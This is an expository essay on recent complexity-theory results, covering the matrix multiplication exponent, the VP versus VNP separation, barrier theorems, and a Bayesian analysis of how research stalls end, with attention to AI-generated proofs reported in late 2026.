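- One multiplication of f by a polynomial with 3b + a − 1 coefficients yields three with b coefficients, one of which has an input and the output exchanged. Placing three polynomials side by side, with enough zeros between them to keep the results apart, would take 3b + 2a − 2 coefficients.

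For a = 2 and b = 1, the last fact turns a polynomial with four coefficients into three matrix products of volume 2. The cost is five multiplications, so 6^(ω/3) ≤ 5, which gives only ω < 2.695. Longer polynomials do better. Amanov and colleagues show that, in the limit of high powers, (2a − 1)^18 multiplications are enough for matrices with a^8 rows and columns. The exponent is then

18 log(2a − 1) / (8 log a).

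This is about 2.476 for a = 1,000 and 2.363 for a = 1,000,000, and it approaches 18/8 = 9/4 as a grows.

The original proof used Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that turns the search for the best combination of such steps into an optimization problem, and did not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave explicit algorithms. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the spectrum with a variant of a tool introduced by Coppersmith and Winograd. Much of the technique was therefore old, and the new parts were the polynomial identities and the separation step.

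The 2014 barriers do not apply to this proof because it doesn't use the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. The 2018 argument does apply to polynomial multiplication for any fixed a, but Amanov and colleagues show that the resulting limit is at most 2 log(2a − 1) / log a, which is about 2.20 for a = 1,000 and approaches 2 as a grows. No single a gives a bound below its limit, but the proof uses infinitely many tensors, so no fixed limit above 2 applies to it.

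### From a barrier at 9/4 to a lower bound

Amanov and colleagues also proved a new barrier, that no combination of the steps in OpenAI's proof can give a bound below 9/4. They constructed a function that assigns a number to every tensor in the argument and obeys all of the argument's rules, but gives 2 × 2 matrix multiplication the value 2^(9/4). Every permitted step is valid for this function, so the steps cannot rule out an exponent of 9/4. They did not know whether the function described real tensors. If it did, ω would be exactly 9/4.

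Their paper appeared on October 22. On November 24 OpenAI proved that ω = 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n².

*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the value 9/4 comes from a way of assigning a weight to each tensor. The two input matrices and the output are placed at the ends of a tripod with three arms of length 1, so any two of them are a distance of 2 apart. Matrix multiplication has three indices, each shared by two of the three matrices. An index with n values contributes log n times the distance between the matrices that share it, so the total weight is 6 log n. A collection of r separate multiplications has one index with r values, shared by all three, and its weight is (8/3)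 log r. No computation can produce a tensor with a higher weight than the one it starts from. Computing the matrix product from r multiplications therefore requires 6 log n ≤ (8/3) log r, so r is at least n^(9/4).

The hard part is showing that such values can be assigned consistently to all tensors. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks' complexity would eventually fall below a lower bound that OpenAI proved separately.

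The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract, multiply or divide elements of the field. For every n ≥ 2, a circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions it uses. For n = 10,000 this is 500 million, twice Bläser's bound. The version that OpenAI formalized in the proof-checking language Lean gives the exponent for circuits without division.

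The result is an impossibility theorem in this model, but it does not cover Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the entries. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), expects the same bound to hold for Boolean circuits but does not expect a proof for a long time. He had considered 2.25 a plausible final value but never thought anyone would prove it.

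### How much the barriers explained

The limit of 2.3725 explains well why higher powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor brought so little improvement. Le Gall's record was less than 0.0004 above it, and the next one, in 2021, was only 0.000004 lower than his. The limit does not explain why the 1990 record stood for twenty years. The ordinary method could have improved it at any time, but the calculations for the fourth power were laborious and the third power had been a disappointment.

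The limit of 2.3078 is above the true value, so the broader version of the laser method with q = 5 could never have reached that value. But the records stopped at about 2.371, and the barrier does not explain the gap of 0.063 between the records and the limit.

Alman's limits of 2.219 and 2.168 are obsolete because both are below the lower bound of 9/4. They correctly showed that the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor could not be used to prove ω = 2, but neither could any other tensor. The true value of ω explains why nobody reached 2. Maier suggests it would explain why methods stalled near 2.37, but it doesn't explain why the records stayed 0.12 above 9/4. The bound of 2.3212 from Strassen's tensor shows that much of this gap came from the way the laser method separates pieces.

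The barriers correctly suggested looking beyond a single fixed tensor for better methods. The sequences of groups that remained open in 2018 even include some whose tensors are closely related to OpenAI's, since the tensor of a cyclic group describes polynomial multiplication in which the exponents wrap around. Most of the record-setting work still used the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor until October 2026. The barriers did not suggest the new separation step, which improves the bound even for a fixed tensor.

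## The algebraic version of P versus NP, settled in 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, and Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979 that they differ. Complexity theorists saw proving the conjecture as practice for proving P ≠ NP, and they had found barriers to a proof similar to those for P versus NP.

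### The determinant and the permanent

The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products. Each product contains one entry from every row, with no two entries from the same column, and the sum runs over all ways of choosing them. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign. The matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the permanent ad + bc and the determinant ad − bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) gives the example of a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), for which

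permanent = 1·4 + 2·3 = 10 and determinant = 1·4 − 2·3 = −2.

An n × n matrix has n! of these products, which for n = 30 is a 33-digit number. Gaussian elimination avoids most of this work for the determinant. Stuart Berkowitz's algorithm needs only additions and multiplications, and a circuit of about n^4 gates is enough, or 810,000 for n = 30. The work required by the best known methods for the permanent roughly doubles each time n increases by 1. Herbert Ryser's formula takes about n^2 · 2^n steps, which is almost a trillion for n = 30.

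The permanent of a matrix can count the solutions to a problem. Suppose a square matrix has a row for each person and a column for each job, with a 1 where the person can do the job and a 0 otherwise. Its permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a different job that they can do. Valiant proved that computing the permanent of such 0-1 matrices is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

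### Algebraic circuits, VP and VNP

An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, combines them with addition and multiplication gates, and can reuse intermediate results. The 2 × 2 permanent ad + bc takes three gates, two for the products and one for the sum. The circuit has to produce the polynomial itself. Correct values on inputs 0 and 1 are not enough, because different polynomials, such as x^2 and x, can agree on those inputs.

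VP is the class of polynomial families f_1, f_2, ... for which the number of variables, the degree and the circuit size of f_n all grow at most polynomially in n. It contains the determinant. VNP is the class of families of the form

f_n(x) = Σ g_n(x, e), summed over all strings e of m zeros and ones,

where m is polynomial in n and the polynomials g_n are in VP. The string e corresponds to a certificate in NP. A problem in NP asks whether at least one certificate is valid, while a polynomial in VNP adds up a contribution from every e. For the 2 × 2 permanent, a single bit is enough:

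g = e·ad + (1 − e)·bc.

When e = 1 this is ad, and when e = 0 it is bc. Their sum, ad + bc, is the permanent. For larger matrices, e specifies which entry to take from each row.

Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP over every field of characteristic other than 2, meaning every field where 1 + 1 is not 0. Any family in VNP can be written as the permanents of polynomially larger matrices whose entries are variables and constants. VP therefore equals VNP exactly when the permanent has polynomial-size circuits. In characteristic 2, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, and separating the two classes requires another polynomial, such as the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which has one term for every round trip that visits each of n points once.

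### A rehearsal for P versus NP

Valiant suggested that an algebraic approach might make it easier to tell the permanent from the determinant. A Boolean circuit can manipulate bits in any way that yields the right answers, so it has more room for shortcuts than an algebraic circuit. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can also use many more mathematical tools when variables have a broad range of values, such as all fractions.

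If NP-complete problems need Boolean circuits of more than polynomial size, then VP differs from VNP, as Valiant conjectured. For fields such as the complex numbers, the known proof of this implication assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Anthropic proved earlier in November 2026. Proving P ≠ NP by such a circuit lower bound would therefore also have settled Valiant's conjecture, and many experts saw the conjecture as a necessary first step. Nobody has proved the reverse implication. Still, days before the two proofs appeared, Aaronson said in an interview that a superpolynomial lower bound for the permanent would make him readier to believe that AI was close to proving P ≠ NP.

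For decades the algebraic problem looked almost as hard as the Boolean one. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (early November 2026) still gives t log t, up to a constant factor, as the best known lower bound on general algebraic circuits for an explicit polynomial with t variables and polynomial degree. Strassen laid the groundwork for this bound in 1973, and he and Walter Baur completed it in 1983. In August 2026 OpenAI proved that division-free circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need on the order of n^2 log log n gates. For n = 1,000, log log n is about 3.3, so the bound is little more than the work of reading the matrix's million entries.

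Researchers had more success with circuits that have a constant number of layers. Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved superpolynomial lower bounds for them, and Michael Forbes extended the result to every field. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) explains that the permanent therefore has no polynomial-size circuits of this kind. But the theorem also applies to the product of a long list of matrices, which is in VP, so it could not separate VP from VNP.

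### Algebraic natural proofs

In 2017 and 2018 two groups independently adapted the natural proofs barrier to polynomials: Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk; and Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf. Their central notion is an equation for a class of polynomials, which is a nonzero polynomial D that takes the coefficients of another polynomial f as its inputs and equals 0 whenever f is in the class.

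In this example, a polynomial f = ax^2 + bxy + cy^2 is easy if it is the square of a single expression px + qy. Then a = p^2, b = 2pq and c = q^2, so D = b^2 − 4ac is 0 for every easy f. For f = xy, D is 1, so xy is not easy.

An algebraic natural proof uses an equation D for all polynomials with small circuits, and D must have a circuit of size polynomial in N, the number of coefficients. A polynomial in 10 variables of degree up to 10 has N = 184,756 coefficients. The limit on D's circuit size corresponds to constructivity in the Boolean setting. Largeness holds automatically, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point.

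No such proof exists if every nonzero D with a small circuit gives a nonzero value on at least one polynomial with small circuits. This assumption replaces the assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. It was less secure from the start, because algebraic complexity had no counterpart to factoring, which has withstood decades of attacks. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk proved the assumption only for restricted types of equations D.

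There was even some evidence against it. In *On the Existence of Algebraic Natural Proofs* (2020), Ramya, Saptharishi and Tengse, together with Prerona Chatterjee and Kumar, showed that efficient equations do exist for the polynomials in VP whose coefficients are bounded. Over finite fields they exist for all of VP. The idea is simple if the field has a sufficiently large number q of elements:

1. Choose a small set H of points such that every nonzero polynomial with a small circuit is nonzero at some point in H.
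2. In a field with q elements, v^(q−1) is 1 for every v other than 0. The factor 1 − f(h)^(q−1) is therefore 0 if f(h) ≠ 0, and 1 if f(h) = 0.
3. Multiply these factors for all h in H. The product is 0 for every nonzero f with a small circuit. It is 1 for any f that is 0 on all of H, and some nonzero f has this property because H has fewer points than f has coefficients.

One more factor handles the case f = 0. The equation is easy to compute because f(h) is a weighted sum of the coefficients of f.

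Such equations did not help prove Valiant's conjecture, because the same results hold for VNP. The permanent's coefficients are all 0 or 1, so any equation for the bounded part of VNP is also zero on the permanent. In support of the barrier, Ramya and colleagues also showed that if the permanent needs exponentially large circuits, VNP as a whole has no efficient equations over fields of characteristic zero. It was therefore unclear before 2026 whether the barrier applied to VP.

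### Geometric complexity theory

In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed geometric complexity theory, a program that aims at P versus NP but starts with the permanent and the determinant. Every polynomial can be written as the determinant of some matrix whose entries are variables, constants or linear expressions. The program's first goal was to show that for the n × n permanent this matrix must have more than polynomially many rows.

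For each m, the determinant's set consists of all polynomials that are determinants of m × m matrices of this kind, together with limits of such polynomials. Linear changes of variables map this set to itself, so mathematicians can use representation theory, the study of symmetries, to split the functions on it into building blocks. The permanent has a similar set with its own building blocks. If the permanent's set lies inside the determinant's set, each block occurs at least as often for the determinant as for the permanent. In the simplest version of the plan, researchers would look for a block that occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant. Finding one would prove that the permanent needs a larger m.

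Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved in 2016 that no such blocks exist once m is at least n^25. This plan therefore cannot show that m must exceed n^25, but separating VP from VNP requires a bound above every fixed power of n. Their theorem depends on no unproven assumption, but it is a barrier only to a narrow family of techniques. A proof could still compare how often each block occurs.

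### The proofs of November 23

Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, appeared less than four hours before OpenAI's. Both prove that computing the n × n permanent takes more than polynomially many gates over every field of characteristic other than 2. Anthropic's paper also separates VP from VNP in characteristic 2. According to Zhou, OpenAI added a stronger bound on November 24 that holds for the permanent outside characteristic 2 and for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field.

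The table below shows each bound as a power of n for two very large values of n, with the unknown constant in the exponent set to 1 and logarithms in base 2.

| Proof | Lower bound on circuit size | n = 2^1,000 | n = 2^1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 23 | exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) | n^10 | n^100 |
| OpenAI, November 23 | exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) | n^5.6 | n^32 |
| OpenAI, November 24 | exp(Ω(log^2 n / (log log n)^2)) | n^10 | about n^2,500 |

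All three exponents grow without limit, so no polynomial number of gates is enough. The bounds are still far below the roughly 2^n gates of the best known circuits.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs in Lean. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, which has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. OpenAI's paper is 30 pages long, and its Lean version has about 440,000 lines. The paper's lower bound also covers border circuits, which only have to approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy, but the Lean version covers only exact circuits.

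Aaronson found the two arguments similar on a first reading. Both contain a highly nontrivial "compression" step and end with a diagonalization. The proof of Williams's lower bound for NEXP has the same overall shape, because small circuits, if they existed, would shorten certain computations by more than diagonalization allows. Fortnow gives a more detailed description of Anthropic's proof on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof distinguishes two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, Strassen's theory, which also led to the new results on matrix multiplication. A rank argument settles one case and a diagonalization settles the other.

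### A second route through tensors

A few days later Zhou derived the separation another way, using the weights for tensors from OpenAI's papers of November 24. The polynomial is defined on k points, where each pair of points shares a label with q possible values. Each point has one variable for every combination of values of its k − 1 labels. Each way of assigning values to all the labels selects one variable per point, and the polynomial is the sum of the products of the selected variables over all assignments. With three points and q = 2, it has 12 variables and 8 products, and it is the trace of the product of three 2 × 2 matrices.

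The polynomial is in VNP because it sums an easily computed product over all labelings. It has N = k · q^(k−1) variables. Zhou proves that, for suitable large q, computing it takes at least roughly q^(k^1.5/3) gates. This is about N^1.9 for k = 30, N^5.8 for k = 300 and N^18 for k = 3,000. If VP equaled VNP, a single fixed power of N gates would be enough for every k.

A simple rank argument does not give this bound. If the points are split into two groups with r and s members, the coefficients form a matrix with one row for each choice of variables in the first group and one column for each choice in the second. This matrix has rank q^(rs), while the matrix for a product of one factor for each group has rank 1, so writing the polynomial as a sum of such products takes at least q^(rs) terms. A small circuit breaks the polynomial into a sum of simple terms, but different terms may split the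 points differently, and the rank for one split puts no limit on terms that use another. Zhou's proof assigns each label a direction in space and uses the weights to get a bound that holds for all the splits at once.

### The barriers compared with the proofs

Fortnow's outline fits Aaronson's view that diagonalization lets the new proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. Rank arguments are usually algebraically natural, because a matrix of coefficients has low rank exactly when the coefficients satisfy certain equations, which set determinants to 0. The case that uses diagonalization would then be the part of the proof that the barrier doesn't cover.

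The proofs do not show whether the barrier's assumption is true. The result by Ramya and colleagues needs an exponential lower bound for the permanent, and the new bounds are not exponential. Even if the assumption holds, it explains only a small part of the stall. In its usual form, the barrier concerns superpolynomial lower bounds. General lower bounds had stopped at t log t, and the barrier does not rule out a natural proof of t^2.

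The relation to relativization is less clear. Aaronson writes that there is probably a story about how the proofs evade an algebraic version of that barrier, "but I don't know how to tell it yet". One of his readers asked whether an algebraic version exists at all. If it does, the non-relativizing ingredient may well be in the compression step, because ordinary diagonalization relativizes.

The theorem of Bürgisser and colleagues correctly indicated that the simplest plan of geometric complexity theory would not lead to a proof. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, yet it answers the program's first question by showing that an m × m determinant can express the n × n permanent only if m is at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)). Fortnow could not say what this means for the program's future.

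### What carries over to P versus NP

According to Fortnow, the closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is the claim that polynomial-size circuits with about (log n)^2 layers cannot count the solutions of NP problems. Proving this would be a major result, though a weaker one than proving that NP problems need circuits of more than polynomial size. VP ≠ VNP implies neither, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Fortnow's example is deciding whether a circuit ever has an output other than 0. This is NP-complete even for Boolean circuits with two layers. For a circuit in VP, a randomized program can decide it by evaluating the polynomial at a random point, where a nonzero polynomial is almost certainly not 0. Fortnow concludes that the proof supplies no technique that can handle the full power of ordinary computation.

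张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites New Scientist comments by Tom Gur of Cambridge and Varun Kanade of Oxford. Gur thinks the result goes far beyond earlier techniques and is a powerful tool whose range researchers still have to explore. Kanade thinks that P versus NP needs new mathematical methods.

Tensor methods have already produced one new lower bound for Boolean circuits. Daniel Weis used the theorem about lists of distinct words from OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof to show that some problem in P needs at least on the order of N (log N)^η gates on inputs of N bits, for some constant η > 0. The best earlier bounds for explicit functions in P were constant multiples of N, such as 3.1N or 4N. Weis's result is the first proof that linear-size circuits are not enough for every problem in P. Zhou extended the bound to deciding whether certain very simple formulas are satisfiable.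 Proving P ≠ NP this way would require a bound larger than every power of N, for a problem in NP.

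## What a stall shows with and without a barrier theorem

Researchers often conclude from a long stall that a problem needs new techniques. This conclusion is stronger if they would probably have found a proof by now had known techniques been enough. A barrier theorem shows that certain techniques cannot work. Researchers can use Bayes' theorem to weigh both kinds of evidence together.

### An illustrative calculation

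Suppose that, before anyone works on a problem, an observer assigns the following invented probabilities:

- 0.5 that known techniques suffice,
- 0.4 that a proof exists but needs new techniques, and
- 0.1 that no proof exists, because the statement is false or independent of the axioms.

After a stall, the observer updates these probabilities by multiplying each one by the chance of such a stall if that possibility is true, then dividing each product by the sum of all three.

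After a long stall with many people working on the problem, the chance that nobody has found a solution might be 0.05 if known techniques suffice, 0.7 if new ones are needed, and 1 if no proof exists. The probability that known techniques suffice is then

(0.5 · 0.05) / (0.5 · 0.05 + 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 1) = 0.025 / 0.405 ≈ 6%.

Now suppose someone proves a barrier theorem for a family of techniques that accounted for 0.4 of the original 0.5. Only 0.1 remains for known techniques outside the family, and the result drops to 0.005 / 0.385, or about 1%.

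If the stall has been short and few people have worked on the problem, the three chances might be 0.8, 0.95 and 1. The probability that known techniques suffice would then still be 45%, and the same barrier would lower it to 14%.

| Evidence | Known techniques suffice | New techniques needed | No proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Long stall | 6% | 69% | 25% |
| Long stall and barrier | 1% | 73% | 26% |
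| Short stall | 45% | 43% | 11% |
| Short stall and barrier | 14% | 68% | 18% |

In both cases the barrier divides by five the odds that known techniques suffice. This lowers the probability by 31 percentage points after the short stall, but by only 5 points after the long stall, when the probability was already low. A barrier therefore changes the estimate most when few people have tried. The relativization barrier appeared only four years after Cook posed the P versus NP problem. The algebrization barrier appeared after 37 years, when the stall alone was already strong evidence against known techniques.

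The calculation assumes that people tried known techniques outside the family as thoroughly as those inside it. This is often unrealistic, since theorists tend to prove barriers for the techniques they use most. Suppose the chance of missing a proof was 0.0125 inside the family and 0.2 outside it. The average is still 0.05, so the long stall alone again gives 6%. But the barrier now lowers this only to 0.02 / 0.40 = 5%, because most of the failed attempts used techniques that the barrier rules out anyway.

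### OpenAI's release of October 2026

The results OpenAI released on October 6 give a rough idea of how often known techniques are enough to solve stalled problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. That is a success rate of about 9%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

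If the model only combined known techniques, then those techniques suffice for at least 9% of these problems. The true share is probably larger, because a few hours of computation cannot exhaust all combinations. Suppose it is half, or 2,000 problems. The model solved 372, so known techniques would still suffice for 1,628 of the 3,628 unsolved problems, or 45%. One failed attempt would therefore lower the probability that known techniques suffice for a given problem only from 50% to 45%. Within seven weeks of the release, AI systems had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved both the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP.

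The overall rate of 9% is not an estimate for stalled problems in general, because OpenAI chose the problems and the rate does not separate long stalls from short ones. Still, it is more informative than a list of successes alone, since ten successes in 20 attempts would mean something very different from ten in 1,000. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had published solutions, each costing less than $2,000, to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that attempts at other major problems had failed.

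### Landau–Siegel zeros

One of the October results ended a stall in number theory that had lasted for decades. Let d be a whole number other than 1 that is not divisible by any square above 1. For an odd prime p that does not divide d, set χ(p) = 1 if d leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, and χ(p) = −1 otherwise. This rule extends to a function χ on all positive whole numbers that repeats with some period q, and number theorists study the function

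L(s, χ) = χ(1)/1^s + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + ...

A Landau–Siegel zero is a real number β just below 1 with L(β, χ) = 0 and 1 − β less than a small constant divided by log q. As long as such zeros were possible, number theorists could not prove good uniform estimates for how many primes leave a given remainder when divided by q. Carl Ludwig Siegel had proved a weaker bound on β, but it involved a constant that nobody could compute.

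OpenAI proved that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Guo, 2026) gives the bound (1 − β) log q > 1/100, so for q = 1,000,000 every real zero is below 0.9993.

The original proof is terse, and Banks (2026) spells it out in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*. In outline:

1. If β were too close to 1, χ(p) would be −1 for most primes p up to a large power of q, when each prime has the weight (log p)/p.
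2. Take the N^4 numbers θ = n₁ + n₂√d + n₃√2 + n₄√(2d), where each nᵢ runs from 0 to N − 1. If χ(p) = −1, then θ^p agrees modulo p with the number obtained from θ by changing the sign of √d, and for some primes also that of √2. For example, with d = 5 and p = 3, (1 + √5)³ = 16 + 8√5, which agrees with 1 − √5 modulo 3.
3. Build a square matrix from powers of the numbers θ and these variants, so that its determinant is not 0. Multiplying the determinant by its own variants under such sign changes gives a nonzero integer.
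4. By step 2, high powers of most primes up to M = N^(4/3) divide this integer, so it must be large. A quarter of its logarithm is at least about S · log M, where S is a number that depends on the matrix.
5. The entries of the matrix are too small for this. They limit the same quantity to about (13/16) · S · log M, which is a contradiction.

In *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, Kerr (2026) replaces the determinant with a counting argument. There are more polynomials of a certain size than possible lists of remainders, so two polynomials produce the same list. Their difference is then 0 at all the points considered, but a theorem that David Masser published in 1981 shows that its degree is too low for that. Kerr says OpenAI's proof is nine pages long. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* that Kerr's version has six pages and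 a later one by Ben Green has five.

Known techniques were enough here. Banks describes the method as familiar from the study of transcendental numbers, and it uses only one fact about L(s, χ), a classical inequality. Kerr's proof relies on nothing newer than Masser's theorem. Yet Tao (2026) mentions many failed attempts in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, so this was a long stall of the kind for which the example gives only 6%. The number theorist Abhishek Saha asked how mathematicians could have missed a five-page proof for decades. Probably many people worked on the problem but few tried this combination of methods. If so, a chance of 0.05 greatly overstates how thoroughly a field has tested the techniques it already has.

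No barrier theorem had discouraged these attempts. The closest thing to a test world was the assumption that Siegel zeros exist. *The Hardy–Littlewood–Chowla conjecture in the presence of a Siegel zero* (Tao and Teräväinen, 2022) derived a combined version of two conjectures about primes from that assumption. A barrier theorem would have required a proof that a whole family of arguments remains valid in a world with such zeros. Nobody had given one, and the assumption turned out to be false.

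OpenAI's October release also contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that no Dirichlet L-function, the type to which L(s, χ) belongs, has a zero with real part above 7/8, which also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts.

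### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b modulo a prime p. If all the equations can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by setting one variable to 0 and working out the others from it. If only 99% of them can hold, this method can spread errors from the equations that don't hold to other variables. The conjecture states that for a large enough p it is then NP-hard to satisfy even 1% of the equations, meaning that a polynomial-time program for this would yield one for every problem in NP. It implies that the standard approximation methods for many optimization problems are the best possible unless P = NP.

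OpenAI proved the conjecture in October. Dana Moshkovitz of UT Austin, who had worked on it since about 2009, sent her first impressions to her husband, Aaronson. She complained that the paper drew on earlier work "without discussing why it can be used despite impossibility results". An impossibility result about a tool usually covers only certain ways of using it, and a proof can get around the result by combining the tool with another idea.

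The main new ingredient seems to be a code, which here means a way of writing a value as a long string that a verifier can test by reading a few positions. Moshkovitz calls it "Hadamard with a noise test" and considers it the proof's innovation. This is evidence against the view that AI only recombines known ideas, but it does not show that the problem required a new one. In her first impressions, Moshkovitz also thought that a proof using the half-space code, which she finds more natural, might still exist. Human researchers were also making progress. 凤凰网 reports that Dor Minzer's group at MIT released a proof of a related variant shortly before OpenAI's announcement.

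Even experts who followed the problem for decades could not judge how far away a proof was. In 2006 Gasarch expected one by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years.

### Barriers and the problems that remained open

Aaronson pointed out that three major statements were missing from the October results, "surely not for lack of trying": P ≠ NP, P = BPP, and the claim that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits. BPP is the class of problems that randomized programs solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. OpenAI did prove the counterpart of P = BPP for programs with very little memory.

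| Problem | Negative results about techniques before 2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Landau–Siegel zeros | No barrier theorem | Settled in October |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Limits on some of the tools | Settled in October |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Limits for methods with a fixed starting tensor | Settled in November |
| VP versus VNP | A conditional barrier, and a limit on one plan in geometric complexity theory | Settled in November |
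| P versus BPP | Relativization and algebrization | Open |
| NEXP and polynomial-size circuits | Relativization and algebrization | Open |
| P versus NP | Relativization, algebrization and natural proofs | Open |

The problems that remained open have the broadest barriers, but this is weak evidence that barriers predict how long a stall will last. Theorists usually look for a barrier only after many failures, so barriers tend to be found for problems that are hard anyway. Strong enough lower bounds for general Boolean circuits would also settle all three open problems, so they are closer to one stall than to three.

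VP versus VNP is a counterexample to any simple rule, because it had barriers but was still solved, by a route the barriers left open. Informal pessimism extended beyond what the barriers ruled out. In an older post, *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson feared that separating the permanent from the determinant would need insights from "yellow books yet to be written", a reference to the yellow covers of many advanced mathematics textbooks. The November 2026 proofs contain difficult new steps but use almost none of the algebraic geometry he had in mind.

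Barriers can still save effort on an open problem. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project that the software company Brilliant started on November 22, in which AI agents work on P versus NP. Some of the agents form a "barrier desk" that compares each new approach with the three barriers and names the one it would run into. After about twenty hours, the project had checked 457 lemmas in Lean, all of them small. Lean does not check the barrier desk's rulings, so a mistaken ruling could lead the agents to abandon a good approach.

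### Predictions about P versus NP

Gasarch gives two reasons not to read much into ten years of failure by AI. The AI may miss connections, and companies may stop looking. Both raise the chance of a stall even if known techniques suffice. If companies gave up early, so that the chances of no solution in the example were 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the probability that known techniques suffice would still be 35%. Gasarch also considers the possibility that AI does everything possible with known techniques within ten years. Further progress would then depend on new ideas from humans or from a different kind of AI.

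Fortnow is more pessimistic. In June 2026, in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, he advised readers to start with something much simpler, such as showing that no quadratic-time algorithm decides whether a formula is satisfiable, and predicted that they would fail at that too. By November he had stopped predicting what AI would prove next, except on P versus NP. In December he explained on Computational Complexity why he expects no proof in his lifetime. To prove P ≠ NP, one must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with every possible setting of its weights. He compared using language models on the problem to many cavemen working together to get to the moon.

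A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be just as confident that humans could not solve the problem in hundreds of years. Patrick's example was the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it meant ruling out every denser arrangement, which could have seemed hopeless at first, but mathematicians eventually found a proof using techniques that did not exist when the conjecture was made.

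Patrick's objection is good because Anthropic and OpenAI also had to rule out infinitely many families of circuits to prove VP ≠ VNP, so that requirement alone cannot make a proof unreachable. Fortnow's stronger argument is that there is no promising approach. If a proof needs new techniques, the disagreement is about how quickly AI can find them, which we cannot infer from the barriers. 凤凰网 cites a podcast in which Aaronson said that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to solve P versus NP with their strongest internal models, so far without success.

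In 2026, Aaronson reported two small changes in his confidence that P ≠ NP. It fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. In odds, it went from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1, then up to 24 to 1. He therefore treated the refutation as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP, and the proofs as about 1.3 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP.

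According to 凤凰网, the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman wrote that the existence of proofs like the short one about Landau–Siegel zeros strongly suggests P ≠ NP, because they are easy to check but took decades to find. This is weak evidence, since P versus NP concerns how the running time of the best possible algorithm grows with the size of the input. The decades spent on one theorem show only that the methods people used to search for a proof were slow.

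## Relativization in AI debate, where the judge is a human

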